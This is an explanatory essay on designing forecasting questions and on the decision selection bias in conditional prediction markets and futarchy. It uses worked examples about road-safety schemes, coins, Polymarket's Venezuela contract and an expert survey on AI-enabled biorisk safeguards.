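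Making a question easier to settle can make it harder to forecast. One expert worried about AI systems taking away people's rights or property. The resulting question resolves yes if AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or meet any of several similar conditions. This is far easier to settle than the original worry, but a forecaster has to estimate the chance of each condition and how much they overlap.

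### A probability or a number

A yes-or-no question is the easiest kind to answer and to score. However, it treats an 11% fall in injuries the same as a 40% fall. Suppose forecasters see the schemes like this, leaving aside ordinary year-to-year luck:

| | Chance that it works | Injuries avoided if it works | Average avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | 60% | 15 | 9 |
| Scheme B | 45% | 30 | 13.5 |

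A question about a 10% fall favours A, but B avoids more injuries on average. Asking for the number of injuries avoided can also favour A if forecasters give the median, which is 15 for A and zero for B because B probably won't work. A council that wants the fewest injuries over many such decisions should ask for the average.

Averages are harder for forecasters to state than probabilities, and they can depend heavily on rare, extreme outcomes. A practical compromise is to ask for the probability of passing each of several thresholds, such as falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. The organiser can score each answer with the Brier score, and the answers together show roughly how the possible outcomes are spread.

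### One measure or several

The council cares about delays as well as serious injuries. Suppose B would add 150,000 hours of delay a year for drivers and bus passengers, while A would add 20,000. The council can ask for separate forecasts of injuries and delays and weigh them in a meeting, which is usually enough when the forecasts are only advice. If it wants a rule or a bonus to depend on the result, it needs a single value. The simplest is a weighted sum of the outcomes.

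With a weight of $200,000 for each injury avoided and $10 for each hour of delay, A is worth $1.8 million minus $0.2 million, or $1.6 million a year. B is worth $2.7 million minus $1.5 million, or $1.2 million. A is ahead again, but it would fall behind if the council valued an avoided injury at more than about $289,000. This calculation is worth doing early, because better forecasts won't settle the choice if nobody on the council can say whether an avoided injury counts for more or less than that. The council should also fix the weights before it sees any forecasts, or people will argue for whatever weights suit their scheme.

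Forecasters don't need to know the weights, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. But separate forecasts aren't enough if the council wants two results together, such as a 10% fall in injuries and delays below some limit. If each has a 60% chance, the chance of both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how they are related, so the organiser has to ask about the combination directly.

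Anything missing from the measure gets a weight of zero. In a futarchy trial, the organisation behind Optimism, a blockchain network, judged grants by the value of the assets that people deposited, which is easy to look up but leaves out much of what makes a project worthwhile. Omissions do the most harm when an organisation pays proposers according to the measure, because a proposer can then gain by shifting costs to areas it doesn't cover. But adding components doesn't always improve the measure, since each one is another number that people can dispute or distort.

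### Early indicators for distant outcomes

If the council cares about injuries over the next ten years, it can't wait for the question to resolve before paying its forecasters. It could ask about an early indicator instead, such as whether average speeds fall by 5 km/h within three months of completion. Suppose that after 70% of past schemes that slowed traffic this much, injuries were lower over the following decade, compared with 30% of the schemes that didn't. If A has a 50% chance of slowing traffic, its forecast for the decade is

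0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%.

If B has a 40% chance, its forecast is 46%, so A is slightly ahead.

Using speed as a proxy for injuries assumes that a scheme affects injuries only through speed. If A slows traffic by removing a cycle lane and moving cyclists in among the lorries, speeds may fall as predicted, but the chance of fewer injuries when they do might be 40% instead of 70%. The forecast for A would then be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 35%, well below the forecast for B. The record of past schemes was accurate, but those schemes kept the cycle lane.

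Proxies can also miss an action's benefits. McCaslin and colleagues suggest the average global temperature in 2040 as an early indicator of whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100. This is a sensible warning sign, but sea walls would protect people from displacement without changing the temperature, so anyone judging policies by this indicator would give sea walls no credit.

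A partial check is to ask a few forecasters to predict the distant outcome under each scheme, assuming the indicator has the same value in both. If they expect A to be less safe than B at the same traffic speed, speed is a poor basis for comparing the two.

### Finding the early questions that matter

Conditional trees are a method for choosing indicators. An expert starts with a probability for the distant question, names earlier events that would change it, and estimates how much each would change it. The events and their links form a simple tree diagram leading to the final outcome.

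A useful indicator must have a reasonably uncertain outcome, and learning that outcome must change the forecast substantially. In the speed example, the forecast for the decade starts at 50% and moves to 70% or 30%, so the expected change is 20 percentage points. This reduces the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, which removes 16% of the uncertainty. Whether the contractor will go bankrupt is a less useful question. If bankruptcy has a 2% chance and would cut the forecast to 10%, then learning that it hasn't happened would raise the forecast only to 50.8%. The expected change is 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 0.8, or about 1.6 points.

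McCaslin and colleagues tested the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, promising $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Answering the best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectually, would remove about 6% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question.

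The gap is large, but popular platform questions weren't meant to predict extinction. The ratings came from only eight people, who made very quick judgments about small probabilities. The ratings also measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether the forecasters do until the questions start resolving in 2030. The interviews and question-writing took so much work that the researchers recommend a smaller version, with one or two questions per interview.

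Trees can also show where people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that a forecaster can take someone else's tree and enter their own probabilities. Two engineers who disagree about scheme A may find that they expect the same speeds and disagree only about how slower traffic affects injuries.

An indicator can be informative about an outcome without helping anyone choose between actions. The council might learn a lot about injuries over the decade from a doubling of fuel prices, but this wouldn't help it choose between A and B if the doubling would reduce injuries equally under both. McCaslin and colleagues also didn't require the links in their trees to be causal. An organiser who wants to compare actions has to ask how each indicator would change the difference between their expected outcomes.

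### A comparison of safeguards against engineered epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions to compare real policies in a 2025 study of whether AI chatbots could help people make biological weapons. According to TIME, it ran the survey between December 2024 and February 2025. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any condition and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

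| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

One kind of safeguard would require AI developers to keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The other would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

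The estimated benefit of the safeguards is the drop from 1.25% to 0.4%, because both figures assume the same dangerous AI. That drop is about two-thirds of the total risk and nearly nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. Comparing 0.4% with the unconditional 0.3% would make the safeguards look harmful. The 0.4% also covers both kinds of safeguard together, so a government can't use it to work out the benefit of DNA screening alone. The estimates also leave out the safeguards' drawbacks, such as the research that scientists could no longer do with openly available models.

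The estimates are almost impossible to check, because at most one of these situations will exist in 2028 and such an epidemic is unlikely in any of them. Suppose someone starts out thinking that 1.25% and 0.4% are equally plausible values for the annual risk. Each year without an epidemic multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by 0.9875 / 0.996, or 0.991, so it would take about 80 such years to halve them. People also disagree widely about small probabilities. When the institute later asked 77 forecasters a similar question, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

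Part of the chain could be checked, and the results were poor. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was then 1.5%. Yet the 77 forecasters, surveyed by the institute later that year or after, gave a median of 0.3%, even though their question covered a slightly broader event that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two groups were different people, so this doesn't show that anyone failed to update as they had said they would. But it suggests that forecasts conditional on an event may be a poor guide to what forecasters say once the event has happened.

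The virology test may also be a weak proxy for danger. It measures advice on laboratory problems, whereas the risk depends on what people can do with that advice. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial that measured this more directly in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks and let a randomly chosen group use language models. Of the novices with the models, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median forecasts had been 27% with the models and 12% without. If the groups were about the same size, four people succeeded with the models and five without, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. It also tested only the models of summer 2025.

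After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also estimated the risk if a later trial found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without, and the median was 0.7%. A laboratory trial is a more useful indicator than the epidemic itself because it produces a result within months. Forecasts of the trial can be scored, but getting from a 25% success rate among novices to a 0.7% outbreak risk remains a matter of judgment.

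Even an epidemic might not settle the question, because Parry and colleagues count accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused, and people still argue about whether COVID-19 began with one.

### When people disagree about what happened

In late 2025 and early January 2026, traders on Polymarket put more than $10.5 million into contracts on whether the United States would invade Venezuela by various dates. On 3 January, US special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro at his compound in Caracas, in a raid that killed 75 people, according to Quartz. Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion. Briefly's *War Profiteers Furious After Polymarket Refuses to Pay Out* quotes the contract's terms, which required that the US "commences a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela" and left the decision to "a consensus of credible sources".

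Both sides had a reasonable case. Foreign troops had attacked the capital and captured the president, and Trump then said that the US would "run" the country. Polymarket replied that his remark, made while he was referring to talks with the Venezuelan government, did not by itself make the raid an attempt to establish control. The facts of the raid were hardly in dispute. The contract turned on what the operation was intended to do, which no outsider could observe, and credible sources don't usually vote on whether something is an invasion. (Deliberate attempts to corrupt a resolution are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

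Other contracts on the same events avoided this problem because they depended on things that reporters could see. One on US forces in Venezuela resolved yes, according to *Polymarket withholds payout on Venezuela invasion bet after US operation*. Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026) mentions another on whether Maduro would be in US custody by 31 January.

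The invasion contract could have done the same. If the organiser wanted any ground attack to count, it could have written: "Resolves yes if US military personnel enter Venezuelan territory by land, sea or air and use force on the ground by 31 January, whatever their purpose and however long they stay." The contract would then have resolved yes after the raid. If the organiser wanted only an occupation to count, it could have written: "Resolves yes if US forces hold the same town, port or airfield for 72 consecutive hours, as reported by at least two of Reuters, AP and AFP. A raid to capture a person does not count on its own." With either wording, traders would have known beforehand whether a raid would count.

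Vague wording makes a forecast hard to interpret even before anyone disputes the result. A price of 15 cents on the original contract could have meant a 15% chance of an occupation that everyone would call an invasion, or a 30% chance of a raid that Polymarket had a 50% chance of counting as one. A government using the price to plan for refugees would need to know which one it meant.

The council would create a similar problem by asking whether injuries will fall "because of" scheme A. The police table records how many people were hurt, but it doesn't show why the number changed. The question should ask only for the count and name the person who will rule on anything the wording doesn't cover. If a gap appears while forecasting is open, that person should publish a ruling immediately and let people revise their forecasts, because the losers will see a clarification made after the outcome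 is known as a change of terms.

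## When a conditional forecast is not the effect of the action

A conditional forecast can be perfectly accurate and still mislead the council. Suppose the city has an even chance of winning a government road grant this year. The grant would also pay for extra police patrols, so injuries have a 65% chance of falling by 10% if it arrives and a 40% chance if it doesn't, whichever scheme the council builds. Scheme A costs more than B, so the council will pick A 80% of the time with the grant and 20% of the time without it. Forecasters who know all this should give A

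0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%,

and they should give B

0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 40% = 45%.

These are the forecasts the council already had. The forecast for A is 15 percentage points higher than the forecast for B because the council tends to build A in years when the city can also afford more police. A itself prevents no more injuries than B. If the council built either scheme without regard to the grant, there would be a 52.5% chance of injuries falling by 10%.

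Statisticians write P(Y | A) for the chance of outcome Y in cases where someone takes action A, and P(Y | do(A)) for the chance of Y if someone imposes A, regardless of what would normally have led to it. In this example, P(Y | A) is 60% and P(Y | do(A)) is 52.5%. The causal effect of choosing A over B is P(Y | do(A)) minus P(Y | do(B)), which is zero here. A contract with a refund pays out only if the city takes the action, so its price estimates P(Y | A).

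Medicine has the same problem. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight reports that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner and richer and smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all. A bettor who thinks the vitamin does nothing should still want to know a stranger's vitamin D level before betting on whether the stranger will die this year.

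### A common cause that misleads the voters

Anders Huitfeldt's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) gives an example in which a market recommends one option although everyone knows that the choice makes no difference. American voters are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, and want to know which of them would make a North Korean nuclear attack less likely. Meanwhile, a rebel may overthrow Kim Jong Un. The world is in one of seven equally likely states:

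| State | Kim overthrown | Election winner | Nuclear attack, whoever is president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | No | Clinton | No |
| 3 | No | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | No | Bush | No |
| 5 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 6 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 7 | Yes | Bush | No |

Clinton wins in three states, one of which contains an attack, so the price of an attack conditional on her winning is 1/3. Bush wins in four states, one of which contains an attack, so the price conditional on his winning is 1/4. A voter who relies on the market will choose Bush. But if somebody imposed either candidate in all seven states, there would be an attack in two of them. Kim's survival is a common cause that makes an attack possible and raises Clinton's chance of winning from one in three to one in two.

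One reader objected that the voters would know by election day whether Kim had fallen. If he had, the risk would be zero under either candidate, and if he hadn't, it would be 1/2 under either. This is correct, and a market that traded after his fate was known would show no difference between the candidates. Huitfeldt replied that the problem arises when people trade earlier. They expect some event to happen between their bet and the vote, and they price in what the voters' choice will reveal about it.

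In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight describes a real play-money market from 2022 on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The price was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks a no-fly zone probably would more than triple the risk, because NATO and Russian planes might clash. But declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were bolder than people had thought, and bold leaders might go on to send tanks. The two prices don't show how much of the 12.6-percentage-point gap comes from the no-fly zone itself.

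Sometimes the outcome causes the action. A company's board may fire its chief executive because the share price has collapsed, which makes dismissal look harmful. Asking about a dismissal next month and the share price in two years mostly avoids this, because the later price can't cause the earlier dismissal. But something else may still affect both. In one of Dynomight's examples, a billionaire who has bought the company is rumoured to hate the chief executive and to be willing to wreck the firm out of spite. If he fires her, the rumours are probably true, so the price conditional on dismissal could be low even if she is terrible at her job.

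### When the decision-makers know more than the traders

Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias. His usual example also involves a chief executive, and a simplified version with numbers shows how misleading the prices can be. Suppose the company is in one of two situations. The board knows which one, but the traders know only that the two are equally likely.

| Situation | Share price if the board keeps her | Share price if it dismisses her | What the board does |
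|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $120 | $110 | Keeps her |
| Weak | $60 | $90 | Dismisses her |

Given what the traders know, the share price would average $90 if she stays and $100 if she goes, so every trader would advise dismissing her. But the contract on keeping her only takes effect when the company is strong, so it trades at $120, while the contract on dismissing her only takes effect when the company is weak, so it trades at $90. Comparing the two prices therefore makes keeping her seem better by $30.

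This board doesn't need the market, since it already knows what to do in each situation. The prices are more likely to mislead a shareholder who reads them as a measure of the chief executive's performance. They could also mislead a board that knows whether orders are up but not how well a replacement would do. If strong orders make that board more inclined to keep her, the prices will reflect the value of the orders as well as her contribution.

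Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* describes his example as a worst case. In it, the board acts on the exact state of the company, and he chose the relationship between the two share prices so that the market would rank the options wrongly. He also drew many other relationships and concluded from them that the problem is rare, but this is weak evidence about real decisions because nobody knows which of his drawings they resemble. The bias can also do harm without reversing the ranking. A council deciding whether A is worth an extra $1 million needs to know how much better A is, and in the grant example the forecasts would put the difference at 15 percentage points when it is actually zero.

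The bias can also make proposals look more alike than they are. Suppose a blogger bans some commenters and lets them appeal. An assistant forwards only appeals that seem to have at least an 80% chance of success, and people bet on each appeal, with refunds if the blogger never reads it. Dynomight points out that even a hopeless appeal may then trade at 80% or more, because the bet counts only if the assistant saw some merit in it. Selection raises the average price, but one reader noticed that well-informed sellers can keep some prices down. Traders who can spot the assistant's mistakes will sell contracts on those appeals at 50%, and someone who buys every contract below 80% will end up with contracts on the appeals that fail.

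According to Hanson, conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. In the grant example, forecasters who knew the result of the city's application would give both schemes the same chance, either 65% or 40% depending on the result, and A's false advantage would disappear. He therefore recommends letting the decision-makers trade, so that their knowledge gets into the price, or letting the market make the decision.

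### Letting the market decide

Huitfeldt also thought that an absolute commitment to follow the market would work in theory. If the price alone determines the choice, the council can't act on private information about grants. But traders may still learn something after they bet and before the market closes.

Imagine a bent coin that has either a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, with both equally likely. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. Now suppose the seller will scan the coin after the sale and refund the buyer unless the scan shows a better than even chance of heads. The buyer gets her money back if it is the 20% coin, so she can pay up to 60 cents without expecting to lose, even though the scan doesn't change the coin. If the seller instead uses a market, and flips the coin only if the final price is above 50 cents, the other traders act as a less reliable scanner.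 They probably know something the buyer doesn't, so if the bet goes ahead, the coin is more likely to be the 60% coin.

Dynomight uses two coins to show that this can rank the wrong option first. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads and a 41% chance that it is always tails. Traders buy contracts on both coins. At closing, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 for each contract on it if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. Dynomight assumes that some traders may work out which way coin B lands before the market closes. The calculation is simpler if the organiser reveals this to everyone shortly before closing.

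If the organiser had to pick a coin before the reveal, A would be slightly better. But suppose a trader buys a contract on B at price *p*. With probability 0.59, B always lands heads. Its price will rise to about $1 after the reveal, the organiser will flip it, and she will gain 1 − *p*. With probability 0.41, B always lands tails. Let *c* be the chance that the organiser then cancels B's market because its price has fallen below A's. She gets a refund with probability *c* and loses *p* otherwise, so her expected profit is

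0.59 × (1 − *p*) − 0.41 × (1 − *c*) × *p*.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even price:

*p* = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41*c*).

| Chance *c* of a refund if B is tails | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 cents |
| 0.04 | 60 cents |
| 0.5 | 74.2 cents |
| 0.84 | 90 cents |
| 1 | $1 |

A's contract is worth 60 cents whatever the chance of a refund, because the decision to flip A gives no information about A. B's contract is therefore worth more than A's once the chance of a refund is above about 4%. The price of 74.2 cents is a correct estimate of P(heads | the organiser flips B), but it is too high as an estimate of P(heads | do(flip B)), which is still 59%.

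The organiser still makes a very good final choice, because the reveal comes before the market closes. The organiser flips B if it always lands heads and A otherwise, so the chance of heads is 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.6, or 83.6%, much higher than for either coin alone. The early prices would hurt only someone who acted on them before the reveal, such as a council that saw B ahead in March and signed a contract before the engineers reported in April.

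### The coin market on Manifold

In 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money exchange Manifold, set up these two markets. He added the public reveal, scheduled for 24 hours before closing. According to Manifold's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed B to 90%, well above A. Someone then created extra markets on the two coins to try to correct the prices, but the large gap remained.

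By the formula above, a price of 90% means that traders expected a refund about 84% of the time if B was tails. They may also have worried that the market would fail to pick B if it was heads. If they thought the market would make either mistake equally often, as in Hanson's later model of this case, the same price implies a mistake about 14% of the time. Neither figure is easy to explain, because with a full day between the reveal and the close, the market should almost never have picked the wrong coin, and the price could have been close to $1. Perhaps traders doubted that everything would go as announced, or had better uses for their play money.

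The market shows that people trade on the chance of a refund, and Dynomight had predicted the direction of the error. It can't show how large the error is in ordinary decisions, because it was a single market with no real money and many of the traders may have known what it was meant to test.

The newsletter argues that the test was artificial because everyone knew the odds for both coins, the organiser had promised to reveal B's nature before closing, and the market decided its own outcome. But only the reveal is essential to the bias, and it is common in practice, since most organisations expect to learn something between discussing a decision and making it. The odds don't have to be known, because traders who are unsure about the 59% will use their average estimate. The market doesn't have to make the decision either. A council that reads an engineers' report before voting will drop a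 bad scheme just as reliably, and traders will expect it to.

The newsletter compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which can give power to the less popular party but is not a reason to abolish elections. The comparison is reasonable as long as market designers can tell when the flaw is present.

### Price, then information, then decision

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the price of B is far too high in Dynomight's examples and that basing decisions on a naive reading of it would be a mistake. He replies that the examples share an avoidable sequence in which traders set a price, information then comes out, and someone uses that information to decide. The bias disappears if no information comes out between the pricing and the decision. Prices in Bailey's market were unbiased at closing time, because by then everyone knew what B was.

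Hanson says he has discussed this problem since a talk in October 1999, and in 2006 he published two precautions. People with access to the decision-makers' information should be allowed to trade, and the organiser should announce the decision just before making it so that the last traders needn't worry about later news. He adds that prices conditional on a random decision also avoid the problem, as the next section discusses.

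Hanson and Dynomight had already argued in the comments under Dynomight's post. Hanson wrote that prices converge to whichever conditional estimate is most profitable, "the one that wins bets", and that decision-makers should use the same one. Dynomight asked whether he was claiming that this estimate would be P(Y | do(A)). Hanson answered that trades and decisions should rely on the same kind of conditional, but didn't say which kind. So he hasn't refuted the claim that prices can differ from causal effects. They disagree mainly about how often the difference matters and how easily an organiser can prevent it.

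Dynomight answered the defence about closing prices by making the closing time random. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, closes the markets on a 1, reveals B's nature on a 2, and otherwise does nothing. The closing and the reveal are equally likely to come first. If the closing comes first, B's price is still the higher one, so the organiser flips B even if it is a tails coin. A trader who holds B therefore gets a refund for a tails coin only half the time, so *c* is 0.5 and the price is 74.2 cents. This price can now be the last one before the decision.

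| Version | Price of B before any reveal | Coin flipped | Chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reveal | 59 cents | A | 60% |
| Reveal before closing | Up to $1 | B if always heads, otherwise A | 83.6% |
| Random closing, which comes before the reveal | 74.2 cents | B | 59% |

Now the misleading price also leads to the wrong choice. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss could be much larger. If the chance that B always lands heads is *q* instead of 59%, the same rules give B a price of 2*q* / (1 + *q*), which is above 60 cents whenever *q* is above about 43%. The organiser could therefore flip a coin with about a 43% chance of heads when a 60% coin was available.

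Hanson suggests splitting the decision into steps. Before each possible decision time, the organiser runs a short market with three options: flip A now, flip B now, or wait. No news arrives between trading and the choice, so A is worth 60 cents and B 59. Waiting is worth more than either. If the organiser still has an even chance of having to choose before the reveal, waiting leads to heads with probability 0.5 × 83.6% + 0.5 × 60%, or 71.8%. The organiser therefore waits, and if the deadline arrives before the reveal, A is chosen because it has the higher price in a last round of trading.

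That solves the problem by adding a round of trading that Dynomight's rules don't allow. A council that sets its own agenda can usually hold such a round, but a ministry facing a flood may have to act on the prices it already has. Traders also have to believe that the decision will happen when the organiser says it will. If the mayor has postponed the last four votes, traders will probably still allow for the chance of a refund when they set prices before the fifth.

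### Information held by the forecasters themselves

Even with a fixed deadline and no announcement, the forecasts themselves can reveal information. Suppose coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Two inspectors have each tested it privately, with a test that is right 75% of the time. B has a 90% chance of heads if both tests favour heads, 50% if they disagree, and 10% if both favour tails. Coin A still has a 60% chance of heads, so the organiser should flip B only if both tests favour heads.

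Each inspector submits a forecast for B "if the organiser flips it", without seeing the other's. The organiser has promised to flip B if the average is above 60%, and A otherwise. What the inspectors should say depends on what they expect the organiser to do when the tests disagree:

| | They expect A to be flipped if the tests disagree | They expect B to be flipped if the tests disagree |
|---|---|---|
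| Forecast after a heads result | 90% | 75% |
| Forecast after a tails result | 25% | 50% |
| Average if the tests disagree | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Coin flipped if the tests disagree | A | B |

If the inspectors expect A to be flipped, one whose test favoured heads reasons that the organiser will flip B only if the other test also favoured heads, so she forecasts a 90% chance of heads for B. An inspector whose test favoured tails doesn't expect B to be flipped, and reports the chance her own test implies. If the inspectors expect B to be flipped, a heads result is enough to get B flipped whatever the other test showed, so it justifies a forecast of only 75%. After a tails result, B will be flipped only if the other test favoured heads, so the chance of heads is 50%.

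Both expectations come true, and every forecast that anyone can check is accurate. But if the inspectors expect B, the organiser flips a 50% coin instead of a 60% coin whenever the tests disagree, which happens 37.5% of the time. The organiser had no private information and followed the forecasts exactly. This can still fit Hanson's sequence, since each inspector's forecast came before the other's test result had any influence. So putting forecasters in charge isn't enough unless they also learn from one another before the deadline.

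Letting the inspectors see each other's forecasts and revise their own would help, because each could then work out the other's result and both would forecast 50%. Market traders do this continuously, which is an advantage over a sealed poll. The bias should shrink as the deadline approaches and there is less left to learn. A busy market may remove most of the bias, but a market with six traders probably won't.

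Another reply, also posted under Dynomight's article, is about a trader whose purchase decides which option wins. Suppose doctors will give a patient whichever cancer treatment has the highest price, and one option is to amputate his left leg. There is a 1% chance that future scans will show amputation to be best. While its price is low, a trader can buy it with almost no risk, because she will get a refund unless the scans favour it. But if her purchase would make amputation the top option just before closing, she can't count on the refund, and should buy only if she thinks it is the best treatment. On this argument, the prices of losing options can be badly wrong while the winner is still the right choice. The argument applies best to a trader who knows she is trading last. A small trader who can't affect the result, or one who expects more news, still has reason to bid too much.

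Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can make the price of a refundable contract always reveal the overall probability that traders have in mind. Suppose the organiser refunds all bets if the final price is below some cutoff, and two traders each think this has a 50% chance of happening. They agree that the coin has a 70% chance of heads if the price ends above the cutoff. If it ends below, one thinks the chance of heads is 30% and the other thinks it is 50%. Their overall probabilities of heads are therefore 50% and 60%. But they disagree only about cases in which everyone gets a refund, so under any formula they expect the same payments and will bid the same amount. The proof doesn't rule out a pair of markets in which the better option usually ends up with the higher price, and that may be all the council needs.

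### Evidential decision theory

Philosophers have a related dispute about rational choice. According to Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, evidential decision theory judges an option by its evidential connections to possible outcomes, while causal decision theory judges it by what the chooser believes about its causal connections to them. In the notation used here, the first compares P(Y | A) across options and the second compares P(Y | do(A)).

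The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor shows you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind. Evidential decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000, because people who do so nearly always get the $1 million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

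If a decision market makes the choice, contracts on leaving the $1,000 trade at close to $1 million and contracts on taking both boxes trade at little more than $1,000, so the market leaves the $1,000. This happens even if every trader accepts causal decision theory, because traders are betting only on what will happen in the cases where their contracts count. Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. In slides from 2002, Hanson had already described decision selection bias as related to Newcomb's problem.

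The same goes for choosing by track record. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that a learner who chooses this way ends up following evidential decision theory. A council that repeats whatever preceded the best results in its resolution record would keep building scheme A, because the city tended to build it in years when it had a grant.

"Evidential" is an accurate label for the prices. This matters for the choice only if making it would still reveal something that traders don't know when they set the final price. Once the grant is public, building A gives no further evidence about police patrols, and evidential and causal decision theory agree. If the closing price alone determines the choice, outside facts can influence it only through a price that everyone can see. Newcomb's problem is an exception because the predictor foresaw the choice and acted on it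 in advance. Road schemes rarely involve such a predictor, but a company's choice of its next product comes closer when rivals try to guess it.

A critique from January 2026 argues that traders can create the problem by themselves, and calls futarchy parasitic on the organisation that it governs. Suppose a city lets a market decide whether to build an enormous monument, and measures success by whether incomes rise over five years. The local economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without the monument, incomes have an 80% chance of rising in a strong economy and a 40% chance in a weak one. The monument wastes money and reduces both figures by five points. Now suppose traders come to believe that markets approve monuments mainly in good times, with an 80% chance of approval if the economy is strong and 20% if it is weak. Then the forecasts are

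with the monument: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 35% = 67%,

without it: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%.

The monument looks 19 points better, although everyone knows it makes things worse. Traders with good news about the economy buy the contract on approval, which makes approval more likely in good times and confirms the belief. They profit from betting on the economy, while the city pays for the monument. Even a slight tendency is enough to cause this. With these numbers, the monument looks better once approval has a 57% chance in a strong economy and a 43% chance in a weak one.

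The argument doesn't depend on a council with private information or an announcement before closing, so Hanson's precautions don't obviously answer it. But the distortion arises only if traders' knowledge of the economy influences the choice without becoming obvious from the prices. If the price for approval were always higher, the city would always build, and approval would reveal nothing about the economy. If trading made the state of the economy clear before closing, the forecasts would be 75% with the monument and 80% without it in a strong economy, and 35% and 40% in a weak one, so the city would reject the monument in both cases. According to the critique, the distortion does weaken when everyone is well informed, but then nobody needs a market. The evidence that the distortion has occurred in real markets is circumstantial at best, but a city could lower the risk by running an ordinary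 market on incomes alongside the conditional ones, so that traders with news about the economy can bet on it directly.

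## Getting causal estimates from forecasts and past decisions

The council wants to know how likely injuries would be to fall if it adopted a scheme for reasons unconnected with the government grant. In the grant example, that probability was 52.5% for both schemes, but accurate conditional forecasts gave 60% for A and 45% for B. To estimate it, the council can change how it makes the decision and settles the bets, or it can correct the forecasts and records it already has.

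### Settling bets only on random cases

The most reliable design, which Dynomight describes, uses a 20-sided die. If the die shows 1 to 19, the organiser refunds all bets and chooses a scheme however it likes, including by looking at the prices. If it shows 20, the organiser flips a coin to choose the scheme, and only bets on that scheme count. The grant can't affect the die or the coin, so when bets count, A is as likely to be chosen with the grant as without it. A's and B's contracts are therefore each worth 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 40, or 52.5 cents.

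Randomising a few decisions does very little if bets on the other decisions also count. If the council randomises 5% of its decisions, with a 50% chance of picking A, then with the grant it would pick A in 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5% of cases, compared with 80% without randomisation.

| Procedure | Forecast for A | Forecast for B |
|---|---|---|
| Council decides every case, all bets count | 60% | 45% |
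| Die decides 5% of cases, all bets count | 59.6% | 45.4% |
| Die decides 5% of cases, only those bets count | 52.5% | 52.5% |

The design assumes that the council will follow the result of the random draw. A mayor may want to draw again if the result is an unpopular scheme. If traders expect her to do so when money is short, the price will again reflect the chance of a grant as well as the effect of the scheme.

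Choosing at random also has a cost. Suppose the city makes 100 such decisions, and the better scheme is worth $400,000 a year more than the other, as A was in the earlier comparison of injuries and delays. The coin decides about five of them and picks the worse scheme in half of those, so the expected loss is 2.5 × $400,000, or $1 million a year. That averages $10,000 a year per decision, which is worthwhile if the prices improve the other 95 enough. Randomising a decision about a no-fly zone over Ukraine would risk much more harm, and Dynomight hopes NATO won't do it. The options don't need equal chances, so the council can give a terrible one a very small chance, as long as the prices don't influence that chance.

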